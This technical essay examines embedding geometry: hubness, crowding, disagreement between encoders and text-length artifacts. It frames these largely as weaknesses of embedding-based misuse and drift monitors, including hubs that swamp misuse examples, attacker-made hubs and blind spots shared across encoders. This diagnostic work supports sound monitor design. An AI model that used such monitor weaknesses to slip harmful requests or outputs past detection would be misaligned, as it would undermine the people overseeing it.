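High dimension alone does not produce hubs. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, spread 20,000 points evenly over a sphere in 32 dimensions and found no hubness, because no point was more central than another. They favour the explanation that a point's neighbours tend to lie on the side where points are more tightly packed, so points in dense regions appear as neighbours more often. Normalised text embeddings also lie on a sphere, but unevenly, so they can still have hubs.

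Real collections usually have several dense regions. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster. Hubness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions but 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions are needed to describe the data. So an encoder that returns longer vectors does not necessarily produce more hubs if its embeddings vary in no more directions than before.

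### False alarms and silent examples

Suppose a monitor stores 1,000 past requests, of which 200 are misuse and 800 are harmless, and gives each new request the label of its nearest neighbour. The counts below are invented. They cover 10,000 new requests, of which 200 are bad:

| Stored examples | New requests matched | Bad requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 misuse example that is a hub | 600 | 6 |
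| 120 other misuse examples | 300 | 150 |
| 79 misuse examples with no matches | 0 | 0 |
| 800 harmless examples | 9,100 | 44 |

The monitor flags 900 requests and catches 156 of the 200 bad ones, a true-positive rate of 78%. Its false-positive rate is 7.6%, and the hub causes 594 of the 744 false alarms. If the 600 requests matched to the hub were matched to harmless examples instead, the false-positive rate would fall to 1.5% and the true-positive rate only to 75%. Counting the matches for each stored example would reveal the hub, which overall accuracy figures would not. Deleting the hub may not help for long because the next most central points then become hubs, as Salvy and colleagues point out.

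The 79 silent examples are harder to judge. An example of a rare attack should seldom match ordinary traffic, so a count of zero does not prove a fault. Engineers can reword each example and check whether the monitor finds the original. If it returns a harmless hub instead, the example gives no protection.

The number of searches also limits how many examples can match. *HypRAG* (2026) reports that a search model that kept only the vector of the first, special token never retrieved 97.45% of 100,000 passages. But the test ran 6,980 queries with ten results each, which could return at most 69,800 different passages, so any model would have missed at least 30%. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that the geometry of the embeddings predicts which documents a search will tend to miss, so engineers may be able to find them before running any queries.

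Other monitors flag any request within a fixed distance of a bad example. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness does not occur when a fixed distance defines the neighbours. This rule does not limit the number of neighbours, so a harmless hub can no longer displace a bad example. However, some bad examples are still closer to ordinary traffic on average than others. With a cosine cut-off of 0.7, an example whose cosines with ordinary traffic average 0.3 will usually cause more false alarms than one whose cosines average 0.1, if both vary by the same amount.

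### How much hubness do text encoders have?

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured the skewness of the counts for four off-the-shelf encoders, with $k=10$. They used posts from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups), news articles (AG News) and a tenth of a large question-and-answer collection (Yahoo Answers):

| Encoder | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
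|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 | 1.81 | 2.02 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 | 1.93 | 2.08 |

The same encoder can thus have severe hubness on one collection and mild on another. All four encoders had been trained on Yahoo Answers, which Nielsen and Hansen think lowered their hubness on that collection.

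The high figures for 20 Newsgroups may be due in large part to blank posts. Nielsen and Hansen report that, of the collection's 268 blank posts, ten had counts above 100 and 252 had counts of zero. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so each blank post has hundreds of neighbours at distance zero, from which the software must pick ten. If it picks the same ten every time, those ten become hubs through tie-breaking alone. Skewness cubes each deviation from the average, so a few such counts can raise it sharply. Engineers should therefore remove blank and duplicate texts before they measure hubness, especially from a reference set of misuse prompts, which may well contain many near-copies.

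### Random vectors and real crowding

Two papers from June 2026 warn that high-dimensional search is unstable, but they use different kinds of evidence. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) uses simulated sets of 500 random vectors, drawn from seven probability distributions in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the gap between the highest and second-highest cosine similarity shrank, hubness grew, and small disturbances changed the nearest neighbour more often.

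The simulated vectors had independent coordinates and did not come from an encoder. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching texts together, so a true match can be much closer to a request than the other texts are. The simulation is still a fair guide to requests that match nothing in the reference set. Their nearest neighbour is close to arbitrary, so a monitor should check the distance before acting on that neighbour's label.

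In *The Crowded Embedding Space*, Ashrafi and Roth (2026) tested embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They kept a small group of texts fixed, added texts from other groups, and measured how often the nearest neighbour of a text in the small group was also in that group. For 100 posts about Mac hardware, this rate fell from nearly 1 to about 0.2 as they added 15,000 posts on other topics. For 50 plots of film noir, it fell below 0.2 after they added about 2,000 plots of action, thriller and crime films. For pairs of duplicate questions, it was still just below 0.6 among roughly 200,000 other questions.

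These experiments measure crowding rather than hubness, since many different texts can push a rare text out of the results without any of them being a hub. Some of the matches counted as failures may also be reasonable, because a noir plot can resemble a crime plot more than it resembles another noir plot. Even so, when a monitor stores a few bad examples among many harmless ones, the harmless ones can crowd out the bad ones in the same way. Ashrafi and Roth suggest restricting the search to the relevant category first. A monitor can do this by searching the bad examples separately, but it then needs a distance threshold, because every request has some nearest bad example.

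### Hubs that reflect real frequency

A high count can also be correct. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied how five language models predict the next token. They treated the ten most probable tokens as a context's nearest neighbours, and called a token a hub if it was a neighbour of at least 100 of 50,000 contexts. The skewness of the neighbour counts exceeded 40 for every model, but the hubs were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. On one set of texts, one of the models, Pythia, was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% of the time when it was another token, so removing those hubs would have made its predictions worse.

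The result does not carry over to distances between texts. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the models' vectors for whole contexts by Euclidean distance, they found hubs among the neighbours of contexts with quite different meanings. But a monitor's stored example can also match often for a good reason. If a third of last month's abuse used one phishing template, the stored copy of that template should match often. Staff can read a sample of the requests that match each frequently matched example, and correct the distances only if those requests are unrelated to it. Attackers can also create hubs on purpose, as *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes.

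### Rescaling the distances

Centring subtracts the mean embedding from every text's embedding. Every text's average dot product with the collection is then exactly zero, so no text has an overall advantage. But texts near the centre of a cluster still have an advantage among nearby texts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* that methods which rescale the similarities work better than centring when a search matches texts with images, video or sound.

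Local scaling judges each distance by how crowded the two points' surroundings are. The version that Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, tested is

$$d'(x,y)=\frac{d(x,y)}{\sqrt{m_x\,m_y}}$$

where $m_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its own $k$ nearest neighbours. Suppose a request is 0.30 from a hub whose neighbours are 0.10 away on average, and 0.36 from a more specific example whose neighbours are 0.36 away. The request's own $m$ is the same in both comparisons, so only the examples' values affect the order. The hub gets $0.30/\sqrt{0.10}\approx0.95$ and the specific example gets $0.36/\sqrt{0.36}=0.60$, which makes the specific example the nearest.

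Schnitzer and colleagues introduced mutual proximity, the share of all points that are both farther from $x$ than $y$ is and farther from $y$ than $x$ is. It is high only when each point is closer to the other than most points are. A hub may be closer to a request than 99% of the other points are. But if only 60% of points are farther from the hub than the request is, the mutual proximity of the hub and the request can't exceed 0.60.

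Across 30 datasets, local scaling lowered average hubness from 2.5 to 0.94, and mutual proximity to 0.29. Nearest-neighbour classification became more accurate mainly on datasets where hubness had been high. On a set of newsgroup posts, the accuracy of a vote among the five nearest neighbours rose from 65.6% to 68.5% with local scaling and 68.4% with mutual proximity. The text datasets in this test represented texts by word counts, not neural embeddings.

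The gains for neural encoders look similar. Nielsen and Hansen first gave every dimension the same bell-shaped distribution, which also centres the data, then normalised the vectors and applied mutual proximity. For all-mpnet-base-v2 on 20 Newsgroups, this cut the skewness from 11.53 to 1.98 and the classification error from 29.5% to 27.2%. On the other two datasets, where hubness was already low, the error barely changed. Among the 540 encoders they trained, the combination always reduced the error when the skewness before correction was above 3. A skewness of 3 is therefore a reasonable threshold for trying a correction, although part of the gain may come from reducing the influence of rogue dimensions.

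A rescaled distance needs a new threshold, and adding examples to the reference set can change the rescaled distances for old ones. Local scaling is also dangerous for monitors because it makes a request unlike anything in the reference set look ordinary. Such a request is far from all its neighbours, so its $m_x$ is large, and dividing by $m_x$ shrinks its distances.

Salvy and colleagues ran into this problem when they used an iterated form of local scaling to compare real data with the output of generative models. They compute the scaling from the real data alone, then reject any generated item whose scaling factor differs too much from those of its real neighbours. In one test on bedroom images, the worst hub among the generated images appeared in the neighbourhoods of 64 real images before the correction and four afterwards. The corrected scores agreed at least as well with human judgements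 of realism in nearly every comparison. The method has not yet been tried on text.

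## Do different embedding models give the same answer?

An engineer who doubts a monitor's reading can embed the same texts with a second encoder and compare. The two encoders may agree on the similarity values, on which pairs of texts are more alike, or on which texts are nearest neighbours. Agreement in one respect does not guarantee the others. Suppose two encoders score the same four pairs of texts:

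| Pair | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The values differ in every row. A cut-off of 0.7 accepts three pairs under encoder A and none under encoder B. The order is nearly the same, since only pairs 2 and 3 change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

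Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Two pairs move by one rank each, so $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$. Kendall's tau is the share of comparisons between two pairs on which the encoders agree, minus the share on which they disagree. They agree on five of the six comparisons, so tau is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

Studies usually compare two encoders' lists of neighbours using the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If each encoder lists five neighbours and three are the same, the lists contain seven different texts and the index is $3/7\approx0.43$. Other studies report the overlap, the fraction of each list that is shared, which is $3/5$ or 60% in this example.

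### Running the same encoder again

In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an encoder produces the same vectors each time it embeds the same text. They embedded the same texts five times in each of eight configurations, using BGE, E5 and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Within each configuration, all five runs produced identical vectors. Searching the vectors was equally repeatable when random seeds were fixed, even with search methods that trade some accuracy for speed.

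Changing the number format moved the vectors by a distance of up to 0.0063 from their positions in the standard 32-bit format. If the vectors have unit length, a shift of that size changes the cosine with a stored vector by at most 0.0063, so it matters only for readings very close to a threshold.

Adding documents to the collection had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues added 1,980 documents to about 7,920, queries kept an average of about 80% of their original top 50, and the documents that stayed remained in the same order. This is roughly the expected result, because the new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took about a fifth of the top 50 places.

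An embedding monitor can therefore pass the simplest test of reliability, at least when its owner controls the model and the hardware, but replacing the encoder is a much harder test.

### Different values, similar order

*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) matched idioms from different languages by comparing their English definitions. The researchers scored 18,785 matched pairs with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 with the OpenAI model and 0.78 with the Qwen model. A tenth of the pairs rose by less than about 0.01 and another tenth by more than about 0.21, so subtracting a constant would not convert one model's scores into the other's. A cut-off of 0.716 accepted 6,027 pairs with the OpenAI model and 14,108 with the Qwen model.

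The order of the pairs was much more stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.784. Even so, if both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the two encoders would rank two pairs in opposite orders about one time in five. Ye and colleagues also used the OpenAI encoder to select the pairs, keeping only strong mutual matches, so the correlation could be different on ordinary traffic.

### Half the neighbours in common

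Wang and colleagues also gave the same 100 queries to their three models and compared the 50 documents that each retrieved from a collection of 5,000:

| Models | Overlap of the top 50 | Kendall's tau on shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| BGE and E5 | 54% | 0.38 |
| BGE and Qwen | 45% | 0.34 |
| E5 and Qwen | 43% | 0.32 |

Two random lists would share only 1% of their documents, so the models' lists overlap far more than they would by chance. But nearly half of the documents BGE retrieves are missing from E5's list. Of the documents that both retrieve, the two models rank about 69% of pairs in the same order (tau = 0.38). The Qwen model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model rather than the family's dedicated encoder, so the comparison of BGE with E5 is more representative of off-the-shelf encoders.

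Agreement can be much lower in larger collections. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 encoders on five datasets and found a Jaccard index below 0.5 for most pairs of encoders when each retrieved ten texts. The best match for text-embedding-3-large reached about 0.6 on the smaller datasets but only 0.18, or about three shared texts out of ten, on the largest, which had 171,000 documents. These averages cover only 25 queries per dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain.

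The same encoders looked very similar by another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, you make a table of the similarities between every pair of texts for each encoder, centre both tables, and take the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector. Two encoders can have a high CKA because they separate broad subjects in the same way, even if they disagree about which ten texts are closest to a query.

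### Why close texts agree better than distant ones

*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the same text in two databases built with different encoders, using only the vectors. The method needs a few texts whose vectors are known in both databases. With 15 such texts, it found over 90% of the matches in a collection of financial questions and answers, which would be impossible if the encoders arranged texts in unrelated ways.

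The method works because contrastive encoders agree on small distances. Chen and colleagues grouped pairs of texts by their distance under one encoder, then computed the correlation between that encoder's distances and a second encoder's within each group. The correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs and fell to nearly zero for distant ones. Grouping itself lowers correlations because distances vary little within each group. The near-zero correlation therefore shows only that the encoders rank similarly distant pairs differently, and they may still agree on which pairs are close and which are distant.

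The nearest neighbours show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues ran 100 queries on a collection of scientific abstracts:

| Encoders compared | Jaccard index, nearest neighbour | Jaccard index, nearest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two contrastive encoders | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| GloVe and fastText | 0.1 to 0.17 | 0.1 to 0.17 |

With one neighbour per query, the index is either 0 or 1, so its average is the share of queries for which both encoders chose the same nearest text. For two contrastive encoders, that share was 70% to 80%. For the nearest 50, the index corresponds to an overlap of roughly 54% to 62%, slightly higher than Wang and colleagues found for BGE and E5. When Chen and colleagues compared a contrastive encoder with GloVe or fastText, the index fell to about 0.2. These two older models lack contrastive training, but they also differ from modern encoders in giving each word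 a fixed vector.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the pattern. Suppose that a text's matches scatter evenly in every direction around it. In contrastive training, the best balance between pulling those matches closer and spreading all the embeddings apart then stretches the text's surroundings equally in every direction, by an amount that depends on the weight $\lambda$ of the spreading. For a text $y$ close to $x$, two encoders $f_1$ and $f_2$ give

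$$\lVert f_1(x)-f_1(y)\rVert\approx\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_2}\;\lVert f_2(x)-f_2(y)\rVert$$

Distances between nearby texts thus agree across the two encoders up to a scale factor, so both encoders rank a text's neighbours in the same order. This argument assumes idealised training and evenly scattered paraphrases, though real paraphrases may not scatter evenly. The scale factor can also vary from text to text if the encoders were trained on different kinds of matching pairs, so no single conversion would translate a threshold from one encoder to the other.

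### Do neural networks converge on one geometry?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. If they are right, the choice of encoder might matter less with each generation of models. In their main test, they gave 1,024 pictures to image models and the captions to language models. More capable language models matched the image models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

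*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argued that model size inflates similarity measures such as CKA. When vectors have many dimensions and there are few items, even two unrelated sets of vectors have a CKA well above zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

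To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrated each score against a permutation null, the range of scores that arises when the items are matched at random:

1. Compute the score $s$ on the correctly matched items.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times, for example.
3. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st of the 201 as the critical value $c$. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
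4. If $s$ is below $c$, set the calibrated score to zero. Otherwise compute $(s-c)/(1-c)$, which keeps perfect agreement at 1.

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 after calibration if the critical value is 0.30, but 0.37 if it is 0.05. When the raw score is the best match over many layers, each shuffle must apply to all the layers and be followed by a new search for the best match. Otherwise the calibration would not correct for the extra chances of a high score that come from searching many layers.

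Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, because chance overlap is only $10/1{,}023$, about 1%, however long the vectors are. But the models differed on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on one global geometry.

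In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied that this comparison mixes two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. They built a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network. This share also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968 across 204 pairs of models.

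You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1, according to how well the models agreed on its distance after rescaling:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln(d_1/d_2)|}{t}\right)$$

Mismatches lower the scores more when $t$ is smaller. The local and global scores kept 86% and 83% of their unweighted values at $t=1$, 39% and 35% at $t=0.1$, and less than 6% at $t=0.01$, where even a 1% mismatch cuts the weight to 0.37. These figures are roughly what one would expect if the rescaled distances typically differed by 15% to 20%, which is far from total disagreement but enough to move many readings across a fixed threshold.

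A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged both sides. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the paper's tests, these links made up about 88% of the tree links that two models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. The paper also found that calibration can remove or reverse a real trend in CKA, because the critical value for the best layer match is higher for models whose vectors vary in more directions. When fixed layers were compared instead, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families of language models. It is therefore still an open question whether global geometry converges.

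Even agreement on neighbours depends on the number of items in the comparison. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so choosing them requires finer distinctions. Two encoders that agree on a small test set may agree less on a monitor's full reference set.

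Most of this evidence compares language models with image or video models. Shi and colleagues included three sentence encoders, but compared them with image models rather than with each other. Two text encoders should have more in common because both learn from text. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) is more relevant because it compares five language models with each other, using two sets of 160 prose passages. The rank correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.65, but two models had the same nearest neighbour for only 32% of passages in one set and 41% in the other. These general models agreed less often than Chen's contrastive encoders, even though agreement should be far easier with 160 passages than with thousands.

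### Verdicts based on distances and on rankings

Monitors that flag outputs beyond a fixed distance are the most sensitive to a change of encoder. In the idiom test, more than twice as many pairs passed the same cut-off under one encoder as under the other. Engineers can correct the number of alarms by setting a separate threshold for each encoder, such as one that flags the top 5% of its scores.

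The two encoders would still flag different texts. If their scores had the rank correlation of 0.784 from the idiom test and followed a bell curve, only about half of the texts in one encoder's top 5% would also be in the other's. If the bank from the earlier example replaced its encoder and kept the same number of alarms, about half of them would be for different answers. The overlap may be even smaller for drift scores, because they flag large distances, on which encoders agree least.

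A monitor that gives each request the label of its nearest known case is less affected by the choice of encoder. It doesn't depend on the scale of the distances, and contrastive encoders usually agree on which text is nearest. When they disagree, the label changes only if the two nearest cases have different labels. An engineer can measure how often that happens by running past requests through both encoders. But if the monitor also requires the match to be close enough, it needs a threshold, which depends on the scale of the distances, as the drift score does.

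Comparisons between large groups of texts can be more robust than judgments about single texts, because averaging cancels some of each embedding model's quirks. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares how similar different models' fictional patient descriptions are under three sets of instructions. The three average similarities, over 15,000 descriptions, stayed in the same order when BGE replaced all-mpnet-base-v2 as the embedding model.

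Agreement can still depend on how researchers combine the scores. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026) used eight encoders to measure how close three ethical theories are to two sections of the EU's AI Act. All eight ranked the theories in the same order when the comparison used the average embedding of each document. When it used smaller parts of the documents, the second and third theories swapped places in 6 to 8 of the 16 combinations of encoder and section.

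### What a panel of encoders can fix

A monitor could also use several encoders at once and flag an output when most of them do. Suppose each of three encoders catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches about 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags about 0.7% of the good ones. If they all make the same errors, the vote leaves both rates unchanged.

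Encoders are often closely related. *Map of Encoders* (2026) shows that the nearest neighbours of several popular encoders are copies or fine-tuned versions of the same model. Caspari and colleagues found that bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large produce almost the same embeddings, even though they have different publishers. Using all three would take three times as much compute as using one and add almost no information.

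Encoders with different origins can still miss the same errors. Parupudi's results on PAWS showed that even well-spread encoders have trouble distinguishing texts that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Every encoder on the panel may therefore place the bank assistant's wrong answer about overdrafts close to the approved one. If all three encoders miss the same 15% of bad outputs, for example, the vote catches at most 85%, however well the encoders complement each other on the rest.

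Engineers can test for shared errors by running all three encoders on known bad outputs and counting how many they all miss. If each encoder misses 20% and the errors are independent, all three should miss the same output 0.8% of the time. If all three miss nearly 20% of the outputs, the monitor needs a different kind of check, such as a language model that reads the answer, rather than a fourth encoder.

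## Does the reading change when only the length of the text changes?

Encoders from different developers can share an error because of a simple property of the texts, such as length. In August 2026, a paper on six million Reddit comments reported that conservative users began writing more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users did not. The author withdrew the claim in November, when Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, traced the result to a change in comment length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, worked out how this happened. Most of their tests need little more than embeddings and word counts.

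### Uniformity as the length of a vector

The comments come from two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, between 2019 and 2025. Users there label themselves with a political tag. To measure how alike a group's comments were in a given month, Liu took the average cosine over pairs of comments. For $n$ embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of unit length, with sum $s$, this average is

$$H=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_i\cdot x_j=\frac{s\cdot s-n}{n(n-1)}$$

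The product $s\cdot s$ includes every embedding multiplied by every other, plus $n$ products of an embedding with itself, each equal to 1. Subtracting $n$ leaves only the pairs. The mean vector $m$ is $s/n$, so the formula can also be written as

$$H=\lVert m\rVert^2-\frac{1-\lVert m\rVert^2}{n-1}$$

With 1,000 comments and $\lVert m\rVert^2=0.92$, the last term is 0.00008, so $H$ is almost exactly the squared length of the mean vector, which is the random-pair baseline of that month's comments. Anything that moves the embeddings towards a shared direction raises $H$, even if it has nothing to do with meaning.

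Liu originally averaged the token vectors of DeBERTa-v3, a language model without contrastive training. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 under this encoder, so $H$ could vary only a little.

### How a flattening line became a sudden rise

Comments by right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives averaged 109 words in 2019 and 61 in 2022, then stopped getting shorter. Their $H$ fell over the same years and then levelled off. Liu's method fitted a straight line to the months before December 2022, extended it, and tested whether the later months lay above it.

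Suppose $H$ is 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.92 in four successive years. The best-fit line falls by 0.007 a year and predicts 0.91 for the fifth. If $H$ stays at 0.92, it is 0.01 above the line, and the analysis counts this as a sudden rise in uniformity even though nothing changed that year.

Liu originally estimated the rise at 0.0081. The political claim rested on comparing this group with left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal. Liu and Shu estimated the difference between the two groups' rises at 0.0089, using a sample of 915,225 comments.

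### Changing the length and little else

Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 150, 80, 40, 20 and 10 words. Shortening the text from 150 words to 10 lowered DeBERTa's average cosine from 0.968 to 0.904, a change eight times as large as the reported rise. BGE's average fell from 0.612 to 0.452, so contrastive training alone does not make an encoder insensitive to text length. The average for all-mpnet-base-v2 stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

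DeBERTa's result may simply come from pooling, since averaging over more tokens keeps less of what distinguishes one comment. The part $R$ that differs between comments, roughly $1-H$, was 9.6% of the embedding's squared length at ten words and 3.2% at 150 words.

Cutting a comment also removes some of its content, so this test can't separate the number of words from the amount of content. Liu and Shu next replaced each comment with a whole one of about the same length, drawn at random from any group and any month. This length-only placebo keeps each month's mix of lengths but not its topics, politics or authors. Over fifty random draws, the placebo gave an average difference between the groups of 0.0072, which is 81% of the real 0.0089. For right-leaning users, its monthly values had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones.

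Short comments might still differ from long ones in subject or tone. To rule this out, Liu and Shu simulated every month from a single pool of 8,000 long comments, cutting them to match the lengths of the comments people wrote that month. The simulation produced a difference of 0.0069, which is 78% of the real one. With BGE, the real difference was 0.0151, and the simulation reproduced 96% of it. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the real difference was only 0.0031, and the simulation reproduced all of it, so a less sensitive encoder reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

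They also simulated two groups in which nothing changed in December 2022. Comments in one group shrank by 30% over the first two years and then stayed at that length, while those in the other never changed in length. The analysis still found a significant rise at that date in 55% of runs under DeBERTa, 70% under BGE and 10% under all-mpnet-base-v2. A sound test would find one in 5% of runs. Even when neither group's comments changed in length, 10% to 15% of runs gave a false alarm, so the statistical test itself overstated significance.

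### Comparing texts of similar length

Liu and Shu recommend length stratification as the correction. They sorted the comments into five bands, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed $H$ within each band, and averaged the five values with equal weight. A month's reading then no longer changes just because it has more short comments.

With DeBERTa, this lowered the difference between the groups from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations of the monthly values. The difference was 0.44 with BGE and 0.08 with all-mpnet-base-v2, and none of the three differences was distinguishable from zero. Because even DeBERTa no longer showed a clear effect, Liu attributes the original error more to how the comparison was set up than to the encoder.

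The corrected result is weak evidence that the two groups changed equally. Liu calculates that the test would detect a difference between them 80% of the time only if it reached 3.5 standard deviations, and the difference under the original measure was just 2.38 on the same scale. The placebo and the simulation are stronger evidence against the political claim. The corrected test is more informative for right-leaning users alone, where it gives a rise of 0.13 standard deviations (95% interval from -0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 under the original measure.

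Five length bands don't hold length fully constant, especially since the top band has no upper limit. Liu also adjusted for average length within the bands, which barely changed the results. Deleting the leading principal direction was much less dependable. With DeBERTa, it gave a difference of 15.1 standard deviations when the data started in 2019 and -2.3 when they started in 2021.

Liu's original paper also contained a warning. It repeated the analysis with 2,377 different dates in place of ChatGPT's release, and the estimate for the real date fell almost exactly in the middle of the estimates for the other dates. Liu now argues that this should have been the main test.

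### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

On Reddit the comments had become shorter. Liu and Shu found the same error in the opposite direction on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using 575,000 answers from eight of its sites between January 2018 and March 2024. The two largest technical sites seemed to grow more uniform after ChatGPT's release:

| Site | Average length before and after | Rise in DeBERTa's $H$ | Rise in the placebo |
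|---|---|---|---|
| Super User | 103 and 109 words | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Unix & Linux | 95 and 110 words | 1.63 | 2.09 |

The rises are measured in standard deviations of each site's monthly values. Because the placebo rose more than the real measure, length alone could explain the whole effect, and on Super User an increase of six words was enough.

The bias also differed between encoders. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity fell as answers grew to about 40 words. Under BGE, which had been very sensitive to length on Reddit, similarity stayed nearly flat on these answers. Engineers therefore can't rely on an encoder's published length bias and need to measure it on their own texts.

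### Shared news and exposed studies

$H$ can also change when more people write about the same subject, even if the way they write stays the same. Liu and Shu chose 30 political events in advance and measured the similarity between forum comments from different discussions each week. Similarity rose by 1.3 to 2.1 times the normal weekly variation in the week of an event and the week after, and was back to normal by the sixth week. None of 500 sets of random weeks produced a rise that large. Comments within the same discussion did not become more alike, so people were writing about the same subject rather than converging on one way of discussing it.

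To see how common the length problem might be, Liu and Shu rated 31 studies that use embeddings to measure whether texts are becoming more alike. The table gives the number they rated at medium risk or higher:

| Encoder | Comparisons at one time | Comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model used as an encoder | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
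| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The ratings are the raters' own judgement, and a high rating means only that the conditions for the error are present. Half of the comparisons over time, the kind most drift monitors make, were at risk, compared with four of the other 19.

One of the exposed studies, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), measures AI outputs directly. The researchers gave the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and embedded the answers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average cosine distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

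Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text, so a model that lists more uses produces a longer text. They left the effect of output length to future work. The distance fell in all 1,000 random selections of models they tried, but if most newer models write longer answers, every selection would share that bias. Their conclusion that models are converging may well be right, but we can't tell from the distances alone how much of the fall comes from length.

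### When centring reverses a real effect

Centring is a common remedy for a high baseline, but it didn't remove the effect of length in the Reddit comments. DeBERTa's average cosine after centring was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short comments lay in one region away from the mean, and very long comments lay in another.

Liu and Shu found a worse problem in a well-known 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser. Some participants saw ideas from a language model before writing short stories, and their stories were more alike than those written without help. Participants were randomly assigned to get help, so a measure that works should detect this effect.

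The reading from raw embeddings did change when only the length of the text changed. Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories with their three encoders and compared writers who had seen one AI idea with writers who had seen none. With raw embeddings, the assisted stories were more alike under every encoder, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After Liu and Shu centred the embeddings and renormalised each vector to length 1, AI help seemed to have made the stories more varied. The effect changed sign under every encoder, to -0.39 under BGE, -0.30 under DeBERTa and -0.23 under all-mpnet-base-v2.

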